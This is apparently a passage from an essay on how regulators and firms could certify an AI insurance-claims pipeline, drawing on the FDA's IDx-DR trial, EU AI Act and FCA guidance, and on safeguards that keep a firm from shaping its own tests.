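Aviation uses measured failure rates for hardware. Levy and Katz give the example of jet engines, whose manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole system. Levy and Perl want to treat a neural network more like an engine than like flight software, because nobody can inspect its millions of learned values line by line. That is reasonable, but the safety record of certified software doesn't show that it will work.

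### Other ways to decide what is good enough

Many regulators and firms would not start from a fixed number. The alternatives ask for different evidence.

| Position | What the log has to show | What rate it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a number | Every run of the announced test, judged by a definition of failure set in advance | An upper bound below p* |
| Match the people who do the work now | The pipeline's and the handlers' decisions on the same claims | The difference between two failure rates |
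| Rely on governance and oversight | Who was responsible, what they saw and when they intervened | No fixed rate, but trends and alarms |
| Keep AI out of critical uses | That no excluded claim or action got through | The failure rate of the barrier |

Comparing the pipeline with human claims handlers avoids the argument over what failure rate society should accept, since society already accepts the handlers' rate. The comparison can also be inexpensive. Suppose the pipeline and the handlers decide the same 1,000 claims, and a panel judges the decisions without knowing who made them. Both get the same eight claims wrong, the pipeline alone gets ten others wrong, and the handlers alone get 22 others wrong. The error rates are then 1.8% for the pipeline and 3% for the handlers. If the two were equally good, the 32 claims that only one of them got wrong would split at least this far in the pipeline's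 favor only 2.5% of the time, so the pipeline is probably better.

The same pipeline would fail a 1% limit. If the handlers got only 0.3% of claims wrong, a pipeline that passed that limit could still make three times as many mistakes as the people it replaced. Comparing the pipeline with human handlers also ties the standard to the current service, including its faults. An average error rate also hides differences in the kinds of mistakes made. Twenty tired handlers make different kinds of mistakes, whereas a pipeline that misreads one policy clause refuses every customer whom that clause protects.

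Supporters of governance doubt that anybody can list an agent's failures in advance. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, suggest that firms manage agents much like employees. A firm would limit an agent's permissions, require approval for certain actions, log what it does, and test it periodically under realistic and adversarial conditions. The firm would restrict, reconfigure or retire an agent that exceeded its authority. Unlike a single test, this approach can handle unexpected failures and continues after approval.

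Levy and Perl reply that people who oversee fast automated decisions tend to defer to the machine, and that governance documents contain no claims about how often a system fails. The comparison with employees in fact supports measuring failure rates. An insurer checks a sample of a new claims handler's decisions and counts the errors, and it would not let the handler work alone just because of a good employment contract.

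Exclusion is most convincing where calculations show that testing cannot demonstrate the required failure rate. The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, and Taneja and Weber's scheme never lets an agent earn permission to take 13 classes of severe actions unsupervised. Levy and Perl would keep closer human oversight of uses that their method cannot certify. The drawback of exclusion is that nobody benefits from the system in the excluded uses.

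Exclusions can also fail, because Intake has to recognize the excluded claims and may miss some. If the insurer excludes burst pipes, it can test Intake by planting burst-pipe claims among the others. If Intake recognizes 59 in a row, the share it lets through is below 5% at 95% confidence.

### What the FDA asked of an eye test without a doctor

The best-documented approval of an autonomous system in medicine combined all four positions. In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. The system examines photographs taken at a primary care practice and reports a result without a clinician's review. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorized in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy*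 (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten practices. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs. Expert photographers then took better and wider ones, which three readers at a specialist center graded without seeing the device's result. The device had to reach a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) of 85% and a specificity (the share of other patients it clears) of 82.5%. The table converts both measures to failure rates and adds AEYE-DS, a similar device from 2022. The percentages and patient numbers for AEYE-DS come from two pages on Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records, and its failure counts were calculated from them. The last column shows exact binomial bounds calculated from the counts.

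| Device and failure | Highest failure rate allowed | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, disease missed | 15% | 25 of 198 | 12.6% | 17.2% |
| IDx-DR, false alarm | 17.5% | 65 of 621 | 10.5% | 12.7% |
| AEYE-DS, disease missed | 18% | 4 of 57 | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| AEYE-DS, false alarm | 13% | 35 of 405 | 8.6% | 11.3% |

The AEYE-DS rows are less certain because the two database pages differ on whether the results refer to one photograph per eye or two. For a third device, EyeArt, Innolitics gives 655 participants and a sensitivity between 92.9% and 100% depending on the group, but not the number of diseased patients in each group, which is needed to calculate a bound.

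IDx-DR's observed miss rate was below 15%, but its upper confidence bound was not. The formal hypothesis test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and it did so comfortably. The device missed 25 of 198 diseased patients, and it could have missed at most 21 to show a miss rate below 15% at 95% confidence. An authority that requires 85% sensitivity for approval should therefore say whether the measured value or the confidence bound has to meet it.

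The result also depended on which patients were counted. The device gave no result for 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten counted as misses, the device would have detected 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83.2%, which is below the threshold. Leaving them out is defensible because the instructions, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, require staff to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. Another 40 patients had no grading from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, with the device wrong about all 40, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%.

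The device did best on the most dangerous cases, but there were few of them. It identified 37 of 38 patients whose sight was at risk, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 11.9%. It also identified all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, for which the upper bound is 17.1%.

A claims pipeline that was wrong as often as IDx-DR would make more than a thousand mistakes a month. That error rate is easier to accept in an eye test because many patients would otherwise get a less sensitive examination or none. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended examinations. If people with retinopathy attend no more often than others, doctors would find fewer than 37 of every 100 cases even at the highest of those rates. False alarms do little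 harm, since a specialist examines everyone the device flags.

The device nevertheless had to find 85% of the disease, more than the doctors found in any of the three studies. A device that found 40% would have beaten the doctors in two of them.

The authorization also limits use to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera model. For this type of device, the FDA also requires a training program, confidence intervals for every measure, and a protocol that defines which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The analysis may not treat several samples from the same patient as independent without justification. An insurer that runs each test claim ten times could apply the same rule to the repeated runs.

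An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. A regulator that relied on that result would have expected the system to miss three cases in every hundred, but it missed 13 in real practices, where staff were newly trained and the reference standard was stricter.

### What the law and financial supervisors require

The general accuracy rules for AI contain no such figures. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to demonstrate accuracy and robustness before they reach the market, but it sets no acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl point out that Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 9, on risk management, require technical documentation without specifying what form the evidence must take. The postponement of the high-risk rules also covers these articles.

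Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published examples of good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the 20 case studies create no new requirements and prescribe no single model. The FCA found that firms using AI responsibly manage accuracy "through proportionate controls", test outcomes for different customer groups, and monitor live results.

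The FCA therefore leaves each firm to set its own acceptable failure rate. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists a clear risk appetite (how much risk a firm will accept) as an example of good practice. It also reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. The FCA criticizes firms that exaggerate the accuracy or reliability of their systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). For example, an insurer would be exaggerating if it advertised a 1% error rate after processing 100 claims without an error.

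In Levy and Perl's first stage, by contrast, the developer may not choose the limit. The FCA's approach suits a supervisor with thousands of firms and uses, because no single limit would make sense for all of them. But it could let two insurers with identical pipelines accept different rates of wrong refusals, and their customers would have no way of knowing.

The FCA expects somewhat more of firms that use AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance" and expects incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. A firm can't report near misses unless it logs them, so this expectation may improve exception records more than a general duty to be accurate would.

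Few firms have yet gone as far as the imaginary insurer. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Mills Review, a study for the FCA of AI in retail finance up to 2030, describes five levels of autonomy, which Mondaq's *The Mills Review* reproduces. The claims pipeline would be at the fifth and highest level, where AI acts and logs its actions for people to review.

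Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that US federal banking agencies and FINRA, which oversees securities brokers, increasingly expect firms to control the risks of unauthorized actions, mishandled data and inadequate supervision. These expectations don't include an error rate. Among the regulators covered here, only the FDA worked with figures, and it agreed on them separately for each combination of disease, patient group and device.

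### Who runs the test and who pays

IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial. The lead researcher was a shareholder, director and employee of the company, and the statistician received consulting fees from it. Abràmoff and colleagues disclose all this, and the trial's design kept the company out of most of the steps where it could have influenced the result.

| How a firm could influence the result | What the IDx-DR trial did | Equivalent for the claims pipeline |
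|---|---|---|
| Set the target after seeing results | The researchers discussed the endpoints with the FDA and registered the trial before it began | The regulator approves p*, the definition of failure and the number of runs |
| Adjust the system during the test | An outside company locked the system and did all maintenance | The assessor controls the prompts, code and model version |
| Stop at a favorable moment | The outside company held the results in escrow, and nobody analyzed them early | The assessor withholds the outcomes until the last planned claim |
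| Influence the judges | The reading center never saw the device's results | Handlers decide from the customer's original message |
| Drop inconvenient cases | A contractor managed the data and audited the practices | The assessor compares the claims with the mail provider's count |

These safeguards cost far less than an independently funded trial, and an insurer could copy nearly all of them. The firm still has some influence, because it chooses and pays the assessor, who may hope for another contract. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning assessors itself and charging firms for the work.

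Levy and Perl hope that a repeatable test will make self-certification less of a problem. Because RoMA needs only a system's inputs and outputs, an outside body could rerun it without access to the model's internal values. To test a claims pipeline, that body would also need the policy database, the weather service and a bank that accepts test transfers, so the insurer would have to cooperate. A regulator could at least keep a set of test claims private so that builders couldn't adjust their prompts to them.

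Supervisors have begun to take part in testing. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each for its AI Live Testing program and promised an evaluation report after roughly 12 months. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* names Advai as the technical partner. A regulator can learn from such a program what firms can measure, but the program is a weaker source of independent judgment because a supervisor that has helped a firm prepare a system may find it awkward to reject that system later.

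Most of the work in a claims test would be judging the claims. If a handler needs 15 minutes to decide a claim afresh, checking the 1,049 claims in the test that allows five failures would take about 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of one person's work. The handlers who do this should not report to managers whose budgets depend on the result.
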